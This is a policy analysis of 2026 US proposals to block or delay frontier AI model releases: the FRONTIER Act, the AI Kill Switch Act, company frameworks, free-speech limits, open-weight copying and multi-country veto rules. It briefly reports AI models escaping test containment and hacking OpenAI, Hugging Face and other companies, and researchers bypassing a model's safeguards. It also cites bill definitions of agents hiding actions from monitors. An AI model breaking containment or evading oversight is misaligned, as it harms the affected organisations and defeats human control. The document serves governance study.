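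The GPT-5.6 preview is evidence against the simplest version of this charge, because within two weeks officials had also held back a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, for a similar reason. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, but Anthropic had already refused a request. The controls on Anthropic ended in less than three weeks, which also counts against a vendetta. Hegseth's department and Lutnick's may have wanted different things. Because officials acted without published criteria, nobody can establish their motive from the public record, and officials had no way to show that they treated Anthropic fairly, even if they did.

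Defenders can also correctly say that Congress had given the executive no better tool. Conner conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay two days before the letter came. But the lack of a statute is a better excuse for using export law than for the rest of the government's conduct, since no law stopped Lutnick from explaining the threat to the company that had to fix it.

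### The missing parts of the gate

The three arrangements had some of the parts of a veto gate, but not the same ones:

| Part | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anthropic told officials before the launch | OpenAI showed officials the model before the launch | Voluntary |
| Standstill period | None | 13 days of limited preview, with no end date set in advance | Up to 30 days |
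| Who can object | Commerce Secretary | White House offices and the Commerce Secretary, informally | Several officials, with no lead agency |
| Grounds | A national security concern, without details | "Mythos-like" ability, with no published test | Classified threshold and undefined terms |
| Default on silence | Release, but officials could still act afterwards | Unclear | Release, since the scheme is voluntary |
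| Override or appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit | None | None known |

Perhaps the oddest part was that the officials' silence gave Anthropic no protection. They knew that Fable 5 was coming and let the launch pass, then demanded its removal three days later. Under the American drug law of 1938, silence gave the seller some protection, because officials who had let a drug go on sale needed new evidence and a hearing to suspend it. Amazon's report was new evidence of a sort, but Anthropic got only a series of phone calls instead of a hearing.

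It is also unclear who examined that evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Yet the 90-minute demand came less than a day after Amazon's first call. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler confirmed that this letter had not gone through such a review and argued that it did not need one. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied equally to everyone.

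A court could have set the directive aside, as the customer's lawsuit asked, but the department lifted the controls a week after the customer filed it. Congress had no special procedure for overriding the directive. It could have passed a law to restore access, but Trump could have vetoed it, and 18 days left little time even for a committee hearing. Conner wanted future restrictions to include disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Several bills introduced over the summer took up some of these proposals.

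A regulator can act quickly and still explain its veto. The FDA can stop a drug trial first and send its written reasons within 30 days. That rule would not have helped Anthropic much, because the ban ended sooner. A drug trial has a few dozen or a few hundred patients, while Fable 5 had been released to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. A law for AI models would need to require reasons within days.

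## The competing American designs of 2026

Between June and October 2026, AI companies and members of Congress proposed several ways for the federal government to check frontier models. They disagreed mainly about who should be able to stop a release. OpenAI would leave that decision with the developer, while Anthropic and two House bills would give the government some power to block releases. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants developers to get official clearance before any release. None of the designs had become law by early December.

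### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block the release. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

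The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't suggest a length. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint therefore includes a standstill period, which ends when CAISI finishes or the deadline passes. The law would also bar federal agencies from using models that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which would give companies that wanted government contracts a reason to wait.

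In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argued that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. She also objected to the deadline rule because it would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest. She suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

Her first objection is the stronger one. Unlike the officials who reviewed drugs before 1962, CAISI could not refuse anything, so a missed deadline would mean losing only its findings and the publicity. That loss would become serious if Congress later gave CAISI a veto and kept the deadline rule.

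### Anthropic's framework and its later draft

Anthropic (2026) argued in a framework published on 10 June that there should eventually be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish their safety tests, issue a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

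A government agency could act if the developer failed to publish a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluator or the developer found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

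The framework has no standstill period, since the developer publishes its safety information when it releases the model. The agency would often hold back a company's next model because of a problem with an earlier one.

Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. One would require it to sue for every remedy, though in urgent cases it could impose temporary restrictions that would end unless a court upheld them within a set period. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so it could do nothing if government scientists discovered a serious danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed. Anthropic recognised that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggested that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

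On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft was narrower than the June framework, which had treated court enforcement as one option among several and allowed action against a "significant" risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

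The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In June Anthropic had argued that Congress should not displace state law unless a rigorous federal system replaced it. After the draft leaked, the company admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten.

### Release under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could raise but not lower, even if smaller models became dangerous.

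The bill sets no waiting period before release. A developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" deploying it, so it could post the report on launch day. Large developers must have a registration on file before they develop or deploy a frontier model, but the registration only gives details such as the company's address, owners and contacts, and no official has to approve it.

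Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor reports at least every six months, on a schedule that need not match the company's launches.

The assessor judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they don't, the assessor recommends changes, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The developer can be fined for failing to reply, but the FRONTIER Act sets no specific penalty for releasing a model that failed the assessment. If the assessor finds that the model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue an emergency order with or without a referral.

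The bill would block state laws on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. The block would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have up to a year to publish the safety frameworks the bill requires. For part of that year, California might be unable to fine a company for breaking its published safety promises, and no federal duty to keep them would yet apply. Khan warned of the same kind of gap in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could easily close the bill's gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

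### How an emergency order would run

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or escaping its developer's control.

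If the Secretary decides that a model probably poses such a risk, the Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent, but must explain the urgency in writing. The Secretary can then serve a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The order must state its preliminary basis and what would end it. Four congressional committees must receive a copy within three days.

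The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and rule. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the review is not independent.

The provisional order expires after 45 days at most, on 15 April. To extend the restriction, the Secretary must by then issue a final order with a written finding that the risk exists. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must also have ruled on it. Otherwise the restriction ends, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

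A final order issued on 15 April would last 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that point. The developer could ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

Courts cannot review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, although they can hear some constitutional challenges to the law itself. After the final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge must uphold it unless it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, a standard much easier for the government to meet than having to prove the danger again in court.

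The June ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this procedure it could have ended before any court examined the evidence, but Anthropic would have received written reasons on the first day.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the procedure as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted a model for that reason in any other way. This would make it harder for a President to repeat the June ban under export law. But officials could still try to give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign intelligence service, and a court would have to decide whether it was the real one.

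### A shutdown order after an incident

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) to address emergencies after they begin. It would require large companies that host AI models to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a model down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order such a company to take proportionate action, including a full shutdown, after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred.

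Some of these incidents are disasters, such as unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. An incident would also count if, outside a test, an AI agent hid its actions from a monitoring system or changed its own safety restrictions without permission, even if nobody was hurt. Lieu's bill would therefore let officials act on some early warnings, but they could not act on a report that a released model's safeguards were easy to bypass unless an incident had followed.

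A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit. The order would have no expiry date, which is strange for an emergency power, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

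The AI Kill Switch Act may also leave a gap for new products. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, a model launched this year would not be covered, however dangerous it was. Homeland Security could probably correct this in the annual update of definitions that the bill requires.

### Warner's bills and the talks in the Senate

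Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, proposed the Secure AI Development Act in July. It would require the government to test the most advanced models before deployment, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). A later Warner bill would give the government 45 days of access to a model. If the developer could then release the model regardless of the test results, the government could delay deployment and advise the developer, but it would have no veto.

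The more powerful negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In September they were debating whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for the federal courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Under the terms summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not settled how much power officials should have or who would run the tests.

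US senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such proof would help an official decide whether to block a model, but asking for it is a much weaker power than blocking.

Advocacy groups feared that the companies would end up writing their own standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others called for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law.

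Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the senators' bill as the most likely route to a law that year but reported disputes over how far it should go. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Punchbowl later reported, according to Newsquawk, that the three senators had come close to proposing a bill but put it on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. Meanwhile, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

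The House moved slowly too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. In late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. He also wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

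The four designs with the most detail compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before release | Developer submits the model to CAISI | None; safety information published at release | Public report, by launch day | None |
| Standstill period | Until CAISI finishes or its deadline passes | None | None | None |
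| Who can block | Only the developer | An agency, or a court at its request | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Test for blocking | None | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| If officials do nothing | Release | Release | Release; an existing order expires | Model stays available; an existing order continues |
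| Length of a block | None | Mainly until the developer corrects the violation | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable | No set end |
| Appeal | None needed | Fast court review | Hearing by the Secretary, then one court | Request to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit |
| Override by Congress | None | None | None | None |

### Who should be able to stop a release

The best argument for evaluators who only advise is that nobody yet knows how to test these models reliably. A mistaken veto would keep a useful tool from people who need it. Developers may also be more open about a model's weaknesses with an agency that can't use them to shut it down. And a company that ignored a published warning would have to explain itself to customers, insurers and perhaps a jury. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor between a company and its users is a legitimate aim, but she replies that a lawsuit can't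 undo a catastrophe. The damage could also be far more than the company could pay.

An agency can act quickly if it can block a model first and defend the decision later, as the FDA can with drug trials. But a mistaken block harms the company immediately, and the official who ordered it may be a political appointee under pressure from the White House. Written reasons and strict time limits reduce this problem, but a developer would have more reason to trust the first appeal if someone outside the department heard it.

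Requiring a court order would better protect companies from favouritism, because officials would have to show their evidence to a judge. Courts can act quickly. Federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. In 1971 the fight over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, went from the first order against the *New York Times* to a Supreme Court ruling in about two weeks.

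The greater difficulty is proof. Frances Kelsey knew of no injuries when she first held back thalidomide, so she would have lost in a court that required the government to show an imminent catastrophe. An AI regulator could easily be in the same position if its tests had not shown whether a model was dangerous.

This is the strongest argument for the mandatory clearance that Third Way favours. The developer would have to justify release, and a regulator with doubts would not have to prove that disaster was near. The regulator would also have few developers to oversee. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency deals with hundreds of chemical notices.

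But those labs release new versions often, and even the harmless ones would have to wait. CAISI might also struggle to hire enough experts. Khan estimates that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and sees salaries as a bigger constraint than computing power. Clearance also makes political abuse easier to hide, because an administration could hold back a disfavoured company's model by not finishing the review. A law could reduce this danger by letting the developer ask a court to set a deadline for a decision.

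A reasonable compromise would be a quick agency order that expired within a week or two unless a judge confirmed it. Anthropic's June framework includes a similar order as an option. Such an order would still work badly unless officials had examined the model before launch, and neither that framework nor the FRONTIER Act requires them to.

### Free speech and prior restraint

Any power to block an AI model may face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or permit rules that prevent speech instead of penalising it afterwards. The government can sometimes justify one, but courts start with a strong presumption against it.

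The main case on procedure concerns film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who later conceded that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the state's procedure could keep a lawful film off the screen for months. The Court required three safeguards: the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and the ruling must come promptly.

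The FRONTIER Act would have trouble meeting these requirements if they applied in full. The developer would have to sue, the judge would defer to the Secretary, and no court could examine the evidence for up to 45 days. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a law on seizing obscene imports only by reading into it a 14-day limit for the government to start a court case. Anthropic's October draft fits *Freedman* much better, because the government would have to go to court and prove its case. OpenAI's blueprint raises the least difficulty, although even a compulsory wait for an evaluation could count as a restraint if it lasted too long.

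But *Freedman* may not apply in full. In 2002 the Court held that a city could require permits for events in its parks without all three safeguards, because the rule applied regardless of what anyone planned to say. Whether AI developers are entitled to those safeguards therefore depends largely on whether releasing a model is speech, and whether officials object to what the model expresses or to what it can do.

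Courts have partly accepted that computer code is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a restricted export. The panel held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code could be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

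A model's weights look less like speech than source code does, because no one can learn much from reading billions of numbers. Its answers look more like speech, because people read them for information and opinions. Courts have not settled whether either counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

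The reason for a block would probably matter more than the kind of file. An order blocking a model because it can break into hospital computers by itself targets conduct, and seems likely to survive if the evidence is good. Blocking a model because the President disliked its political answers should fail. A model that helps users make weapons falls between these cases, because it does so by giving information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the order. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem somewhat by excluding information that is already public.

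### Overruling a block or a permission

The Center for American Progress has suggested letting Congress override executive restrictions on AI models, to correct a block that is mistaken or politically motivated. Courts can already strike down an unlawful block, but they would generally have to uphold a lawful one that was merely too cautious. Whether a model's benefits to millions of users justify a small chance of disaster is partly a political question, and Congress has a better claim than a judge to answer it.

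A congressional override would probably not help much. Congress would be overruling the President's own administration, so it would need enough votes to defeat his veto. It would also have to act quickly, because a first final order under the FRONTIER Act lasts only 90 days. An override would matter mainly if the Secretary kept renewing an order.

Congress could instead require its own approval for long restrictions. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, a provisional order, a final order and one renewal could together last 225 days. If a second renewal needed a joint resolution, Congress would have that long to decide, and a President could not keep a model off the market indefinitely without congressional support. But the restriction would lapse if Congress failed to vote.

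None of these designs includes a procedure for overruling a decision to *permit* a release. Most of them involve no such decision, since the developer can release without asking. The closest equivalent is the assessor's duty under the FRONTIER Act to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. But the Secretary can decline to act without explaining why, and the assessor cannot appeal. State attorneys general can sue a developer that breaks the reporting rules, but the bill gives them no power to seek an emergency order.

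The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress every emergency order and to report on these powers twice a year, but the reports need not cover referrals that led to no order. Lawmakers would therefore learn about any model that the Secretary blocked for too long, but perhaps not about one that the Secretary left on the market after an assessor had considered it an imminent danger. A modest change would require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and to send any refusal to the committees that receive the orders and reports.

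## Applying a gate to models that can be copied and moved

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could serve an emergency order on an AI developer within hours, but its effect would depend on where copies of the model were by then. The proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, by contrast, was a single site in Nevada that would have taken decades to build, so the state could lose the vote in Congress and still have time to fight over water, licences and money. Nevada also had an obvious claim to a say, because its residents would live near the waste.

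A trained model has no fixed site and no host community. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot open sources Kimi K3 as US China AI tensions intensify* (2026). In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. They would fit on a portable hard drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection could copy them in a little over three hours. Running such a model is much harder than storing it because it requires expensive servers.

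### What a 45-day order still stops

Suppose an American company called Orrin launches a model named Sable on 1 September. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary learns that Sable can help amateurs break into hospital networks, and serves a provisional order that lasts until 26 October.

If Sable runs only on Orrin's own servers, the order works well. Orrin can cut off every customer that day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the order can also cover use by Orrin's staff. Attackers keep whatever they already got from Sable, such as a list of flaws in a hospital's software. But they can't ask it for more, and the hospitals get six weeks to fix their software.

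Now suppose Orrin has also given the weights to a cloud company abroad, which serves customers in its own region. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them in the banned activity. That probably includes the cloud company, which could be fined up to $10 million a day. But the fine would have little effect if the company has no business or property in the United States. Its own government may also want the service to continue, especially after allied governments lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

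Whether Orrin can stop Sable on the partner's servers depends largely on what it arranged before sending the weights. If the servers need a new digital key from Orrin every day, Orrin can stop Sable there almost as easily as on its own servers. If the partner holds an ordinary copy, the order reliably stops only the service that Orrin runs itself, and Orrin has to ask the partner to shut down its copy.

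In the third case, Orrin published the weights on launch day. The order still shuts Orrin's service and its official download page, and it can halt work on the next version. It does not stop the thousands of people who may already have copies from using them. The bill extends an order to modified versions of a model, but the order binds only Orrin and people acting together with it. Big cloud companies might agree to stop hosting Sable, which would put it out of reach of many casual users, but a criminal group with its own servers could keep running it.

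A mistaken order is also most unfair in the third case, because Orrin loses 45 days of sales while its competitors keep hosting the same model. A company that dislikes vetoes also has a reason to publish its weights immediately, since that leaves officials with little to stop.

The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out open-weight models. Lieu calls them "a difficult problem" because people can change a downloaded model however they want and the company can't fix those copies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Khan found a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which would make developers report serious incidents even though they can't see what happens on other people's machines.

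### From the LLaMA leak to Kimi K3

Meta's attempt to recall leaked model weights in 2023 achieved little. On 24 February the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and a Stanford team had turned it into a chatbot called Alpaca. Stanford soon closed its public demo, partly because the chatbot made things up, but the team had already published the training data and method.

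No disaster followed the leak, and Meta chose to publish the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July. So the leak does little to show that open weights are dangerous, but it is good evidence that vetting recipients doesn't contain a model once they have the weights, because one careless or defiant person can pass them on.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 deliberately. It opened hosted access on 16 July and announced that it would publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and GZERO Media's *Open vs closed* reported that it did so. An order issued ten days after hosted access opened would have come on 26 July, one day before the scheduled release.

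But the American government had no power to give Moonshot such an order. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that if officials confirmed Moonshot had stolen intellectual property, it could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. These measures could deprive Moonshot of suppliers and customers, but they would not delete existing copies of its model.

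Many American companies opposed broad restrictions on open models. An open letter led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 24 July argued that such models are vital for security, innovation and technological independence, and asked for targeted rules. Twenty-five organisations signed it at first, and 132 had signed by the following Tuesday, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since people who download them need chips to run them. But the security argument has some force, because a hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep using it to find flaws whatever happens to the developer, whereas customers of Fable 5 could not keep using that model in June.

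A veto over one developer also works only until someone else publishes a comparable model. K3 reportedly matched or beat the best American systems on some measures, though Axios warned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. Blocking Sable achieves very little if an open model can already do what worries officials about it, but the block could matter a great deal if the nearest rival is a year behind. An agency with a veto would therefore need to keep testing other companies' models, including foreign ones.

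### Theft, distillation and moving abroad

Holding back a release does not protect the weights from theft. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping the best state hackers would take the fifth. Developers have probably improved since then. A fairly simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At 10 megabits a second, 1.4 terabytes would take about 13 days to transfer, which gives someone a chance to notice. A law that delays a release should require this kind of protection during the delay.

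A rival can also copy a model by distillation, without access to its weights. Stanford trained Alpaca on about 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. One customer could collect that many answers from Sable in the ten days before the order by sending fewer than four requests a minute. Serious distillation takes far more answers, and the copy is usually worse than the original, but a rival could still copy some of a hosted model's ability before officials can react.

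To deal with this, the FRONTIER Act extends an order to models trained largely on the blocked model's answers. But the clause applies only to models developed after the order, so the order would not cover a copy finished on the ninth day unless the Secretary named it separately.

On 22 July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, three in June and the rest in July. If Kratsios was right, a short period of access was enough to be useful, and an order on the tenth day would have come late. Beijing called American accusations of distillation baseless. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

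A developer could also move abroad before it receives an order. Moving afterward would not easily free it from the order, because the FRONTIER Act binds whoever takes over the business. If the developer had already moved, the United States could ban sales of its model to Americans, which is a serious threat to a company that wants American customers. The ban would do much less to protect the hospitals, since someone in a third country could still use the model to attack them.

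### When the waiting period should start

Because no order can retrieve the copies, a standstill period has to come before the weights leave the developer's control. Lawmakers could start it at any of several events:

| Event that starts the wait | What officials can still prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Nearly all later use | Training has no clear end, and many models never reach the public |
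| Internal use | Harm caused by the company's own staff or AI agents | Slows research, and outsiders may not know when use begins |
| Transfer of weights | Copies beyond the developer's control | Misses harm done through the developer's own servers |
| Public release | Use by customers, and copying if the weights are still private | Misses internal use and earlier transfers |
| Major modification | New dangers from extra training or new tools | Somebody has to define "major" for products that change constantly |

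An accident in July 2026 exposed the main problem with waiting until public release to apply a gate, which is that models can cause harm while they are still being tested. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests were meant to measure a research model intended only for internal use. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the system that broke in combined a GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released. Anthropic and Meta later had similar incidents, in which models hacked other companies during security tests.

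A gate at public release could not have prevented any of this. A veto over internal use might not have helped much either, because the harm happened during a test, and officials would need such tests to decide whether to object. The useful rule at this stage is probably to require containment before testing, much as a laboratory must have sealed rooms before it handles a dangerous virus. The reviews that OpenAI described in November begin when a model moves from research to use by staff, after much of the testing.

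In June OpenAI conceded that evaluations triggered by deployment "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility", and proposed periodic outside assessments that would cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act goes further in some ways. It would allow emergency orders on internal use and require large developers to report any catastrophic risks from that use, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

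But the bill's definition of deployment excludes giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. This makes sense for testers who use the model on the developer's servers, but it is riskier for testers who receive the weights, as Meta's researchers did. The bill also lists releasing the weights of a model already on sale as an example of a "substantial modification". It is right to draw a line there, but it requires only a new public report, which the developer can post the same day.

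A better rule would let a developer launch a hosted version first, then require the developer to wait, perhaps for 90 days, before publishing the weights. Officials could learn from real use while the developer could still switch the model off. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch. Moonshot voluntarily waited eleven days between launching its hosted version and publishing the weights.

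The wait would hurt developers that can't afford to host a popular model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own computers. A model can also seem safer while hosted than it will be after release, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Officials would need to try removing the safeguards themselves during the 90 days.

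### Ten authorities and one model

A country can choose its trigger well and still fail if the developer can release the model somewhere else. Suppose ten national authorities each review a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly permitting it. If one permission is enough for release, the model stays off the market only when all ten refuse it. The probability that they all refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance of release is about 65 percent.

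Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the probability that at least one of N parties makes the mistake as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each party's independent probability of making it. They call it the unilateralist's curse when a group acts too often because any member can act alone, even if every member means well.

Requiring all ten authorities to agree creates the opposite problem, because a single mistaken objection can block a harmless model. If each authority independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one objects is again 65 percent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

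A k-of-n rule is a compromise, under which a model needs permission from at least k of the n authorities. With the same error rates, the results for ten authorities are:

| Permissions needed | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a harmless model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 7% |
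| 9 | Almost zero | 26% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

The middle row is too optimistic because real authorities would often read the same test results from the same developer. If all ten rely on one test that misses the danger 10 percent of the time, they will all miss it at once, and the chance of release is 10 percent whichever rule they use.

A voting rule also works only if the losing side obeys it. If release requires permission from five countries and only three give it, those three must still stop the developer from releasing the model on their own territory. Without a treaty that makes them do so, the first row of the table applies.

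The chance of release also depends heavily on how careless the worst authority is. Suppose nine authorities each wrongly permit a dangerous model 2 percent of the time, and a tenth does so half the time. The chance of release is 58 percent, compared with 17 percent without the tenth. Making the other nine perfect would lower it only to 50 percent.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later reply to Bostrom and colleagues, argues that rational parties who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the unilateralist's curse. The original paper similarly calculates that each party should demand clearer evidence of benefit when more others could act. This is good advice for an authority that wants the best outcome for everyone, but one that hopes to attract AI companies has a reason to ignore it.

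### Vetoes built into chips

Some researchers want hardware to enforce the voting rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor, sealed against tampering, that checks each job against a set of rules. A rule might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Governments would hold digital keys, and the chips would accept new rules only if enough governments signed them.

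In the basic version, all the major governments or blocs must sign. This gives each of them a veto over new *rules*, so any one of them can stop the others from adding a restriction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the government most comfortable with risk would then set the level of caution for everyone.

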